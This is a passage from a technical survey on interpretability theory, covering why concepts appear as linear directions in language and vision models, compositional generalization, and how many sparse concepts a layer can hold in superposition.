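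The explanation rests mostly on the assumption that each attribute affects which words appear near a given word more or less independently of the other attributes. This assumption makes M a product over attributes, and straight directions in log M then follow from algebra. The Wikipedia results support the assumption indirectly. Korchinski and colleagues point to exceptions, such as "bank", which has several meanings, and attributes that form hierarchies.

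The basic model isn't sparse. Every word has a value for every attribute, so even "table" must be male or female. An extended version adds a neutral value. In this version, the male–female direction remains, and each attribute gains a second, weaker direction that separates neutral words from the rest.

### Predicting the next word

A language model has to represent whole passages, and its training doesn't involve an explicit table of counts. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, by comparing the last-layer representation f(x) of the text so far with an output vector g(y) for each possible token y. The softmax function turns the dot products into probabilities:

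p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all tokens y′, so it cancels when we compare two tokens:

log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

Log-odds are therefore weighted sums of the representation's coordinates, whatever the layers below do. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) uses this to derive concept directions. In the paper's model, a token fixes the values of a set of binary concepts, while a text fixes some and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

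Suppose that whenever a text leaves gender open, the model gives the male word of any pair 1.5 times the probability of the female one. Then f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) and f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)) both equal log 1.5, about 0.41, for every such text. The two differences are therefore identical within the space spanned by the representations f(x) of these texts.

This condition, called matched log-odds, holds if the concepts are independent. But it is demanding, because it must hold for every pair of words in every text that leaves gender open, even for "man" and "woman" after a phrase about rulers. If gender depends directly on n other concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, so three such dependencies allow up to eight dimensions instead of one.

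Their second derivation uses gradient descent and does not need matched log-odds. Some texts settle the gender, so the probability of the wrong word should be zero. Its log-odds should be minus infinity, which no finite vectors achieve, so training keeps pushing the vectors further in the same direction. If one text settles the gender as male and another as female, then for each pair of words, the difference between the output vectors must have a positive dot product with the first text's representation and a negative one with the second's. This is a classification problem with two points, the two representations. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a problem, with the exponential loss that Jiang and colleagues use, converges to the direction with the widest margin between the classes. The two points are the same for every pair of words, so "king" minus "queen" and "man"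 minus "woman" converge to the same direction.

If training also updates the two text representations, and they start as perpendicular vectors of equal length, their difference converges to the same direction. The proof considers one concept and two texts in isolation from the full training problem, so it shows that training pushes towards alignment but not how strongly it does so in a real model. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the output differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.997. Because the dependencies were random, matched log-odds can't fully explain this alignment.

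Jiang and colleagues also tested Meta's language model LLaMA-2. They computed the average difference between its representations of the same sentences in French and Spanish, and compared it with output-vector differences for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference aligned better with related language concepts than with unrelated ones, but the cosine similarities were well below those in the simulations.

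Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that a token reveals all its concepts. Concepts can have more than two values and depend on each other in any way. Let c be one complete combination of concept values. If the concepts carry everything that the text reveals about the next token, Bayes' rule gives, for every c,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y)

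Averaging over c, weighted by how likely each combination is given y alone, makes the first term independent of the text. The second becomes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities log p(c | x). The third becomes negligible if the text and the next token together nearly determine the concepts, under two further conditions on how much individual tokens change the probabilities. Comparing enough different tokens then allows one to solve for the representation:

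f(x) ≈ B·[log p(c | x)] + b

The list in brackets has one entry for each combination of concept values, and B and b are constants. On this account, a concept's strength in the representation reflects how probable the concept is given the text, not how much of it is present. If the text leaves the concept uncertain, its strength would be intermediate.

The formula is weaker than f(x) = A z(x), because B has a column for each combination of concepts instead of one for each concept. Twenty binary concepts have about a million combinations. Each concept gets a single direction only if the log-probabilities of combinations split into a sum over concepts, which they do if the concepts are independent given the text. Liu and colleagues derive this split for pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, in the limit where each text almost fully determines its concepts.

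They tested a consequence of this on LLaMA-2 and Pythia, a family of openly released language models. For 27 binary concepts, they compared each concept's direction, computed from pairs of words, with the weights of a linear probe trained on the same pairs. Each probe lined up with its own concept's direction and hardly at all with the others. The theory predicts this, but much of it would happen even if the theory were wrong, because a probe that separates two groups must point at least partly along the difference between them, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016.

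### How training aligns a direction

The arguments from prediction describe well-trained models or the limit of endless training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow a concept's direction through the whole of training. They use two concepts, shape and colour, and measure the cosine α between the shape direction among red objects and the shape direction among blue ones. If the vectors v₀, v₁, v₂ and v₁₂ are perpendicular, then

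α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where the noise ratio ν is the squared length of v₁₂ divided by that of v₁. With no interaction, α is 1. In the tetrahedron ν is 1 and α is 0.

The alignment determines whether a probe works on combinations it was not trained on. Suppose we train a shape probe on red objects and use it on blue ones. If the blue groups are far enough apart for a perfectly aligned probe to have an error rate of 2.3%, an alignment of 0.5 raises the error rate to about 16%, and an alignment of zero reduces the probe to chance accuracy.

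Yang and colleagues solve the case of a linear network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. They assume that the output weights are always the best ones for the current representation, and that the four vectors are perpendicular in the inputs, the targets and the initial representation. Each component then grows on its own. If λ is its strength in the representation (proportional to squared length), and x and y are its strengths in the inputs and targets,

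speed of λ = 2γ · x · y · λ / (1 + γλ)²

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty on the output weights. While λ is small, its speed is proportional to its size, so strong components pull ahead, much as in the low-rank bias of deep linear networks. Once λ is large, its speed is roughly proportional to xy/λ. Strong components slow down and the weaker ones partly catch up. In this phase λ grows like the square root of x · y · t, where t is time, so the noise ratio of the representation settles at r, the square root of the product of the input and target noise ratios. The final alignment is

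α = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With an input noise ratio of 0.25 and a target noise ratio of 0.04, the product is 0.01 and r is 0.1. The final alignment is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, which falls between the inputs' alignment of 0.6 and the targets' 0.92.

If either ratio is zero, the final alignment is perfect. Separate labels for shape and colour make the target noise ratio zero, because the targets then contain no interaction. With one label for each of the four combinations, that ratio is 1, and the same inputs give a final alignment of only 0.33. So the choice of labels can determine whether a concept gets a consistent direction, even when the labels carry the same information.

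The two phases of growth also mean that alignment can rise above its final value and then fall back. With smaller starting weights, the peak comes closer to 1 and lasts longer, so training might stop before the decline. This part of the theory is less secure because Yang and colleagues' simplified training matched ordinary gradient descent well later on but not at the start, where only the simplified version showed a clear peak. However, alignment also rose and fell in a small image network they trained in the usual way.

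Adding hidden layers moves the final noise ratio closer to that of the targets. With L hidden layers, the final noise ratio is the input ratio to the power 1/(L + 1) times the target ratio to the power L/(L + 1). In the example above, four hidden layers raise the final alignment from 0.82 to 0.89, and it cannot exceed 0.92 however many layers are added. Extra layers therefore help only if the targets are cleaner than the inputs. Under the same conditions, alignment increases from layer to layer within a network.

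Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two common types of nonlinear function either weaken alignment or leave it unchanged, compared with the weighted sums that go into them. These are smooth S-shaped functions, and ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, along with its leaky variants. ReLU also makes the final alignment depend more on the inputs. Clean targets guarantee perfect alignment in a linear network, but with ReLU, in a symmetric version of the problem, they do so only if the input noise ratio is at most 1. With extremely noisy inputs, the shape directions for red and blue objects end up opposite to each other.

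In small networks trained on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, alignment peaked higher when the starting weights were smaller. The deeper networks ended with better alignment, and later layers were better aligned than earlier ones. Yang and colleagues then replaced the nonlinear function in two large trained models, one block at a time, with a function that leaves its input unchanged. In DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, the replacement improved or preserved the alignment of the shape direction in all 24 layers.

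They also tested the last block of Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, on 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The differences for individual word pairs became more aligned for every concept, and their average cosine rose from 0.207 to 0.242. The accuracy of probes on unseen pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3% and fell for only one concept. Each probe was tested on 80 words, so the gain in accuracy is tiny, averaging less than one word per concept.

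The starting cosine of 0.207 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, which hardly looks like a shared direction, yet the probes were right 94% of the time. Both can be true if each difference consists of a shared vector plus a remainder that varies from pair to pair. The shared vector would then account for about a fifth of the squared length. Averaging the differences over 80 pairs would cancel most of the remainder and leave a vector within about 12 degrees of the shared one. A concept direction in this sense is a statistical regularity across pairs, so adding it to the representation of "water" would not give exactly the representation of "agua".

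### Middle layers and larger numbers of concepts

The main objection to these explanations is that they don't cover the cases where people most often use concept directions. The softmax arguments apply only to the last layer, because that is the only place where the network compares representations with output vectors through dot products. Interpretability researchers often study middle layers, whose representations pass through further nonlinear functions before affecting the output. Under the derivations of Jiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, a middle layer could still store gender along a curve, as long as later layers straighten it out. The arguments fit CLIP better, because its training also applies a softmax to dot products, between its final image and text vectors, but neither group analyses CLIP.

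Yang and colleagues describe the dynamics of hidden layers, but their exact solutions require linear networks and two binary concepts. They also cite a separate result that alignment is perfect for any number of concepts in the best possible solution of a training problem. That result doesn't describe the path of training or layers before the last. The layer-by-layer measurements in small image networks and DINOv3 suggest that the same tendencies operate in nonlinear networks, but those measurements cover only one simple concept in artificial pictures.

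The models also generally have at least one dimension per concept. Korchinski and colleagues obtain exact analogies when the word vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are attributes, and Jiang and colleagues use one dimension per concept in their main simulations. Jiang and colleagues report that directions stay reasonably consistent with fewer dimensions, but their proofs don't explain why. None of the three explanations requires that only a few concepts be active at once, so they explain the directions in A but not the zeros in z(x).

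## Does handling new combinations require separate concept directions?

Word statistics and training dynamics can both produce concept directions, but that doesn't show that a network needs them. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that a network does need them to recognise familiar concepts in combinations missing from its training data, such as a person on top of a cat. They assume that a network can recognise concepts in such combinations and work out what its representations must look like.

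### The grid and the three requirements

Suppose there are m concepts, such as shape and colour, with n values each. The combinations form a grid of n^m cells, and every picture belongs to one cell. A fixed network turns each picture into a representation. For each concept, a linear readout scores every value with a weighted sum of the representation's entries and picks the value with the highest score. The readout learns from pictures in only some of the cells.

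For m concepts with two values each, Uselis and colleagues allow two kinds of training set. One kind contains any 2^(m−1) + 1 cells, just over half the grid. The other contains a starting cell and the m cells that differ from it in one concept, for a total of m + 1. With ten concepts, these sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 cells, respectively. With two concepts, both contain three of the four cells.

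They then state three requirements. Divisibility means that, for every combination, the readout classifies some point in the representation space as that combination. Transferability means that a readout trained on any allowed set classifies every combination correctly, including those absent from that set. Stability means that retraining the readout on a different allowed set leaves its predicted probabilities unchanged for every input. Transferability implies divisibility, but divisibility alone limits how small the space can be.

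If gradient descent trains the readout with cross-entropy loss, these requirements force each representation to be a sum of vectors, one per concept. Changing one concept must also move the representation in a direction perpendicular to the movement caused by changing any other concept.

### A proof with four pictures

Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, as in the second derivation by Jiang and colleagues. This boundary bisects the shortest line between the classes at a right angle. If a class has two pictures, that line can end anywhere on the segment between them.

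Put a blue sphere at (0, 0), a blue cube at (2, 0) and a red sphere at (0, 2). The boundary between cubes and spheres then depends on where the red cube is and which picture is missing from the training set:

| Position of the red cube | Boundary without the red cube | Boundary without the blue cube | Missing blue cube classified correctly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | x = 1 | x = 1 | Yes |
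| (2.5, 2.5) | x = 1 | 5x + y = 8.5 | Yes |
| (3, 3) | x = 1 | 3x + y = 7 | No |

The boundary stays in place only when the pictures form a square. Suppose that neither the shape boundary nor the colour boundary depends on which picture is missing. Any three pictures include one that is alone in its shape class, and the shape boundary is as far from that picture as from the nearest point of the other class. Since this holds for all four training sets, all four pictures must be at the same distance from the shape boundary. Changing the colour therefore moves a picture parallel to the shape boundary and, by the same argument, changing the shape moves it parallel to the colour boundary.

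If we leave out the red cube, the shortest line joins the blue cube to a point P on the segment between the two spheres. If we leave out the red sphere instead, the shortest line joins the blue sphere to a point Q on the segment between the two cubes. Both lines cross the same boundary at right angles and have the same length, so the step from P to the blue cube equals the step from the blue sphere to Q. If P were not at the blue sphere, it would lie partway towards red, and the step from P to the blue cube would lead back towards blue. But the step from the blue sphere to Q can only lead towards red or leave the colour unchanged. Since the two steps are equal, neither changes the colour, so P is the blue sphere and Q is the blue cube.

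The step from the blue sphere to the blue cube is therefore perpendicular to the shape boundary and twice as long as the margin. By the same argument, the red pair has the same step, so the interaction term v₁₂ from the earlier formula is zero. A change of colour runs parallel to the shape boundary, so it is perpendicular to the shape step. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued concepts, which is that sums with perpendicular steps meet all three requirements.

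The requirement for right angles comes from the learning rule, since a linear readout can also work on a slanted grid. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (1, 1), the probe (1, −1) measures "cat" exactly. But if gradient descent trains a probe only on pictures with neither concept, with "happy" alone and with both, it puts the "cat" boundary at x = 1.5. The probe then misclassifies a picture with "cat" alone, which lies at x = 1.

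A different fitting method could avoid this error. If each representation is a sum of parts, 1 + m(n − 1) well-chosen combinations are enough to solve for the parts and then build a readout for the whole grid. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), by the same three researchers, similarly reports that two combinations per concept value are enough.

### The minimum number of dimensions

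Each two-valued concept needs a boundary, and the m boundaries must create a separate region for each of the 2^m combinations. Two dimensions are too few for three concepts, because three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions and there are eight combinations. In general, m boundaries create fewer than 2^m regions whenever the number of dimensions, d, is less than m, so divisibility requires at least as many dimensions as concepts.

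The number of values per concept doesn't affect this bound, because many parallel boundaries can share one direction. But if each value's score may take only two levels, one when the value is present and one when it is absent, then m concepts with n values each need at least 1 + m(n − 1) dimensions. For ten concepts with 50 values each, that is 491 dimensions instead of 10.

Both bounds, like the theorem itself, assume that every combination can occur. They therefore don't cover superposition, which relies on concepts being rarely active.

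### How strong are the assumptions?

The argument depends mostly on stability. With the red cube at (2.5, 2.5), the readout correctly classifies the shape and colour of whichever picture is missing. Divisibility and transferability therefore hold, even though the representations are not additive. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work, so they haven't shown that nearly stable readouts imply nearly additive representations. They also note that developers train an encoder once, on one dataset, whereas the theory fixes the encoder and retrains the readout on different subsets.

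The title of their paper is therefore too strong. Correct answers on new combinations don't require linear, orthogonal representations. The proof also assumes that the answers don't depend on which combinations the readout was trained on. It covers only concepts with two values. Uselis and colleagues test the extension to more values but don't prove it.

The assumption of a linear readout is less restrictive than it looks, because we can count any nonlinear layers before the final weighted sum as part of the network. But the conclusion then applies only to the representation just before that sum, as do the softmax arguments. Nonlinear readouts can also be more accurate than linear ones. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), with up to 500 underlying variables, a method that solves for a sparse code separately for each input reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, while a linear probe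 reached 83%. With more variables, the method was less accurate than the probe because learning a good dictionary became too hard.

The grid also gives each picture a single value per concept, which fails when a picture contains two objects. A red cube beside a blue sphere involves the same concepts as a blue cube beside a red sphere, so a pure sum of concepts gives both scenes the same representation. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that CLIP's representation of a two-object scene is close to a sum of two object vectors, and that these vectors contain more than their separate concepts. Subtracting the concept parts from image representations reduced probes' accuracy on concepts from 94% to 5%, but on whole objects only from 96% to 85%.

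However, CLIP doesn't seem to build its object vectors by a simple rule. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained networks with one hidden layer to predict CLIP's image representations from lists of concepts. On scenes made of unseen objects, the predictions identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. Models they trained from scratch on artificial scenes could recognise unseen objects if their training covered enough of the possible objects. Formulas that multiply concept vectors described these models' representations much better than sums did. Keeping track of which concepts belong together requires such interaction terms, though a sum may work better for recognising which concepts are present.

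### How close do trained models come?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested three families of vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. CLIP and SigLIP both learn to match images with texts but use different losses, while DINO learns from images alone. Each of the three main datasets varies four to seven concepts, such as an object's shape, size and position. They estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging the representations of all images with that value, then measured how much of the variation in the representations the sums of these vectors explain. To stop one dominant concept from inflating the score, they kept only the directions that the probes use and rescaled the representations to vary equally along each.

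The sums explained 40 to 60% of the variation in trained models and 12 to 42% in a network with random weights, well short of the perfect sums in the theorem. In one two-dimensional toy example, a representation with no information about one of the two concepts still scored 56%, so a score near 50% doesn't show that every concept is additive.

In the trained models, directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 (an angle of about 84 degrees), compared with 0.32 in the random network. For values of the same concept, the average in the trained models was 0.53 to 0.55. Some of the near-orthogonality between concepts is expected by chance, since the average for random directions in 768 dimensions is only about 0.03.

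The contrast was also weaker on ImageNet-AO, where each image is paired with an adjective and a noun. For one CLIP model, the average cosine between directions was 0.07 for an adjective and a noun, 0.10 for two nouns and 0.14 for two adjectives. Nearly all the directions were close to perpendicular, even within the same concept.

Uselis and colleagues then trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. On all three main datasets, models with more additive representations were more accurate. The correlation persisted for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened near maximum accuracy. This fits the theory, but a model that barely encodes a concept will probably score low on both additivity and accuracy, so some of the correlation may reflect the general quality of the models.

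Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the need to generalise causes the structure. In a separate experiment, Uselis and colleagues optimised representations directly for classification on artificial grids, without explicitly training them to handle new combinations. In most cases, sums still explained at least 70% of the variation. An ordinary classification loss can therefore produce much of the structure by itself.

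### Compositional sparsity

A more general theory explains why it helps to divide a task into parts, without assuming that the parts are directions. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from steps that each use only a small, fixed number of inputs, and if the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs to the function. "Sparse" here means that each step uses few inputs, not that few concepts are active in z(x).

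Every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time provably has this property. One can translate the program into a circuit of logic gates whose size also grows polynomially, then replace each gate that has more than two inputs with a tree of two-input gates. For example, an AND gate with 12 inputs becomes 11 two-input gates.

A deep network can approximate a function efficiently if the function consists of smooth two-input steps and the network's connections follow them. To achieve an error of ε on such a function with q inputs, the deep network needs about q·ε^(−2) parameters, while a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−q). With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a thousand parameters instead of ten billion.

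But training may be unable to find such a network. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, no efficient method can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. All these circuits are compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity can't distinguish the tasks that networks learn from those they don't.

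Some types of compositionally sparse function are easier to learn than others. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) discusses staircase functions, in which complicated terms build on simpler ones. An example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each input is +1 or −1. A network can learn x₁ first and then reach each longer product by adding one variable. The function x₁x₂x₃ alone has no simpler terms to learn first.

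Data that show the intermediate steps also help. Danhofer and colleagues argue that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there are training examples for each step, and suggest that this is why language models do better when they write out their reasoning. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, claims more broadly that compositional sparsity makes training tractable and improves generalisation, but the paper's learnability theorem also assumes that the data show the inputs each step depends on. Poggio predicts that removing most of the weights in the feed-forward layers of transformers, the networks behind most language models, should cause little loss of accuracy.

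The theory also doesn't imply that people can name the steps. In the proof, the steps are logic gates acting on pairs of bits, and one function can have many decompositions. To add four numbers, a program can compute a + b and c + d and then add the results, or it can add one number at a time. Only the second program computes a + b + c. Danhofer and colleagues list the question of which decomposition a network learns as open.

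## How many concepts can one layer hold?

If every combination of concepts can occur, a layer needs at least one dimension per concept. But most combinations never occur. A photo of a zebra involves stripes, fur and grass, but not the thousands of other concepts a vision network might represent. If only a few concepts are active in any one input, a layer can hold many more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. How many it can hold depends on how much error is acceptable and how later layers read the concepts.

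### Interference

A linear probe bᵢ for concept i gives

bᵢ·f(x) = zᵢ (bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other concepts j. If bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the reading is the concept's true strength plus interference, like the extra 2 that "happy" added to the reading of "cat".

When a layer has more concepts (m) than dimensions (d), some interference is unavoidable. The products bᵢ·aⱼ form an m × m matrix of rank at most d, but without interference this would be the identity matrix, which has rank m. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses this to show that if every probe gives 1 on its own concept, the average squared product between different concepts is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), or about 1/d when m is much larger than d. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and many more concepts, the root-mean-square product is therefore at least about 0.03.

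At that level, a single active concept of strength 1 changes the other readings by about 0.03. Ten active concepts change them by about 0.1 if their contributions have random signs, and by about 0.3 if the signs all agree. Sparsity keeps these errors small by limiting how many concepts are active at once. If a million were active, even random signs would produce errors of about 30, far larger than a true strength of 1.

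### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would actually produce superposition. They gave a small network the sparse code z as its input. Each strength was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the m strengths into d numbers, Az, and then restore them:

ẑ = ReLU(AᵀA z + c)

Each concept's direction is also its probe, and c is a list of adjustable offsets. A negative offset removes small interference, because ReLU turns negative values into zero. The loss is the squared difference between ẑ and z, with more weight on concepts designated important.

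With five concepts and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on sparsity. When all the concepts were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept's strength was zero 80% of the time, it stored four concepts as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case, with two concepts and one dimension. Each concept is independently present with probability p and has strength 1 when present. If the concepts' directions are +1 and −1, the representation is h = z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are their strengths. ReLU(h) then recovers the first concept and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel out. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing one concept and always reporting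 the other as absent gives an expected squared error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

ReLU is essential here. A linear read-out never explains more than half of either concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. Superposition also disappears without ReLU in the larger toy model, because interference from an extra concept always raises the loss at least as much as storing that concept lowers it.

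Sparsity is just as important. If a layer represents three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a ReLU can exactly recover any concept that is active alone. But if all three are active at equal strength, they add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active concepts.

### Reconstruction loss in larger toy models

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important concepts, with 50 active on average. Narrow networks gave some concepts long vectors and others vectors of almost zero length, though all the concepts had identical statistics. Wider networks stored more concepts, and beyond a critical width every concept had a vector. At every width tested, the networks stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

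We can estimate the critical width by comparing the two options for a concept. With k now standing for the average number of active concepts, dropping a concept causes an error of about k/m, because that is how often it is active. Storing it causes an interference error of about (k²/(d·m))·log(m/k). Ignoring constants, the two are equal when

d = k log(m/k)

which is about 265 dimensions in this case. In wider networks, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/d. If some concepts are more common than others, the network stores the common ones first, and it needs a greater width to store them all.

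Guo and colleagues' formulas are approximations. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds for a similar network that has no offsets and replaces ReLU with an odd power, t^q. Cubing, for example, turns an interference of 0.1 into 0.001 but leaves a signal of 1 unchanged. The paper measures how much lower the loss is than that of a network that always outputs zero, when each concept is active with probability p and there are more than d^q concepts.

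Without superposition, the largest possible reduction is of order p·d, since each dimension can represent only one concept. With superposition, it is at most of order p·d^q, and a suitable dictionary achieves this if p is no greater than 1/d^q. With cubing (q = 3), 100 dimensions can achieve roughly the same reduction as a million dimensions without superposition, provided that each concept is active in at most one input in a million.

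The upper bound holds because the q-th power of a dot product between two lists of d numbers is itself a dot product between two longer lists, which contain all d^q products of q entries. The network therefore can't do better than a linear decoder with d^q dimensions. To show that the bound is achievable, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct d^q directions whose overlaps are all at most a constant times 1/√d. They doubt that gradient descent would find such an intricate arrangement. When concepts are active more often, the best known construction achieves a reduction of order d·p^(1/q), which still falls short of the upper bound. For bell-shaped and similar distributions of strengths, that upper bound is of order d once p exceeds d^(1−q).

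### Nonlinear decoding

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of those numbers. In our notation, this means finding z from Az.

Two different codes with at most k active concepts each must not give the same representation. The difference between them can have up to 2k nonzero entries, so every set of 2k directions must be linearly independent. This requires at least 2k dimensions, as *Compressive Sensing* (2026) explains. The earlier dictionary of "striped", "furry", "outdoors" and "wet" fails this test because k = 2 requires four dimensions and it has only three. "Wet" at strength 1 with "striped" at strength −1 gives (0, 1, 1), and so do "furry" and "outdoors", each at strength 1. We could recover the strength of "wet" only because we assumed that strengths were positive.

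With perfectly precise numbers and a random dictionary, 2k dimensions would be enough, but one might have to try every set of active concepts to find the right one. For 10 active concepts out of a million, there are more than 10⁵³ sets. Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed in 2006 that a modest increase in d makes the problem tractable. If d is a constant times k log(m/k), then for some dictionaries one can recover every k-sparse code exactly by choosing, among all codes z′ with Az′ = f(x), the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. Random dictionaries work with high probability, and the method also tolerates small errors in f(x).

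This procedure has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a neuron in the next layer computes just one weighted sum.

### Linear decoding

Garg and colleagues proved bounds on how many dimensions linear accessibility requires if the error must stay below ε for every k-sparse code with strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, a constant times k² log m dimensions is enough, and a constant times (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary.

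The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses a random dictionary in which every entry is 1/√d or −1/√d. Each direction has length 1 and serves as its own probe. The dot product of two directions is an average of d random signs, and the probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of concepts, so when d is slightly more than 4 log m / μ², there is a positive probability that no pair has a dot product larger than μ in size. Setting μ = ε/k limits the total interference from k active concepts to ε. The required d grows with k² because it is proportional to 1/μ².

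The lower bound has to rule out every possible choice of directions and probes:

1. Garg and colleagues say that two concepts interfere if the probe for one gives more than ε/k, in absolute value, on the direction of the other.
2. The matrix of products bᵢ·aⱼ has rank at most d and a diagonal close to 1. A theorem by Alon states that a matrix like this must have a high rank if all its other entries are small. So if d is below the bound, every group of m/(4k + 1) concepts contains at least one interfering pair.
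3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then implies that there are many interfering pairs in total. Some probe must therefore respond to at least 2k other concepts.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input in which exactly these k concepts are active at full strength gives an error above k · ε/k = ε.

If 10 out of a million concepts are active, nonlinear decoding needs about 115 dimensions. For linear decoding, the lower bound is about 500 dimensions and the upper bound about 1,380. These estimates ignore constant factors.

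| Active per input k | Concepts m | Nonlinear decoding | Linear, lower bound | Linear, upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 million | 115 | 500 | 1,380 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 184 | 800 | 2,070 |
| 20 | 1 million | 216 | 1,440 | 5,530 |

Multiplying the number of concepts by a thousand raises these figures by only 50 to 60%, whereas doubling the number of active concepts roughly triples or quadruples the figures for linear decoding. A layer's size therefore limits how many concepts can be active at once much more than how many rare concepts it can hold.

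Including the constants raises the number of dimensions the random construction needs for k = 10 and m = one million from 1,380 to about 22,000. This assumes an error tolerance of 0.5, which is just enough to tell a concept of strength 1 from an absent one. A better construction might need fewer dimensions, but 22,000 is more than the 768 to 4,096 in the language models mentioned earlier.

Adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe doesn't avoid the k² growth. Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound still applies when each concept is either present or absent and the probe only has to distinguish the two cases. ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't separate inputs that the weighted sum has put in the wrong order.

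### Worst case and typical case

The toy networks of Guo and colleagues used the same kind of read-out and stored everything at a width of about k log(m/k). This doesn't contradict the theorem of Garg and colleagues, because the networks minimised their average error, while the theorem requires accuracy on every input, including the one in which all the interfering concepts are active together.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a result for typical inputs. For any particular set of k active concepts, a random dictionary allows accurate linear decoding with high probability if d is at least

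(2k/ε²) · log(2m/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This grows with k instead of k², because contributions with random signs partly cancel. With 10 active concepts out of a million, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 1,530 dimensions, compared with 22,000 for the worst case.

The typical-case bound relies on a weak assumption, that the directions are unrelated to which concepts occur together. In real data, related concepts often occur together. In Vompa's example, if "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which usually helps but causes problems with "Christmas in July". *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Shi et al., 2026) describes trained toy models that use such correlations by arranging related concepts in clusters and circles. The bound could therefore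 be too pessimistic for familiar combinations of concepts and too optimistic for unusual ones.

### Strongly correlated directions

A slightly simplified version of a construction by Garg and colleagues shows how concept directions can be almost parallel while each probe stays nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' directions. Take a dictionary of nearly orthogonal directions cᵢ of length 1 and add two new dimensions, with unit vectors u and v. Then let

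aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3v

All the concept directions now share a large component along u, so the cosine between any two is about 0.9, an angle of roughly 26 degrees. The probes are just as similar to each other, and each probe is about 84 degrees from its own concept's direction. But u and v are perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, so bᵢ·aⱼ equals cᵢ·cⱼ and every reading is unchanged.

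A high cosine between two concept directions therefore doesn't show that a probe would confuse them. This matters for models such as CLIP, whose image vectors all point in broadly the same direction.

### Do trained networks use this capacity?

The bounds describe the best possible dictionaries, which training may not find. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices from trained models, including 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries. For each matrix, they calculated the average squared interference under the best linear read-out. It was 0.6% to 20% above the floor, while random dictionaries of the same shape were within 0.05% of it. The trained matrices also supported 4 to 40 fewer active concepts than the random ones before some concept lost its reliable linear read-out.

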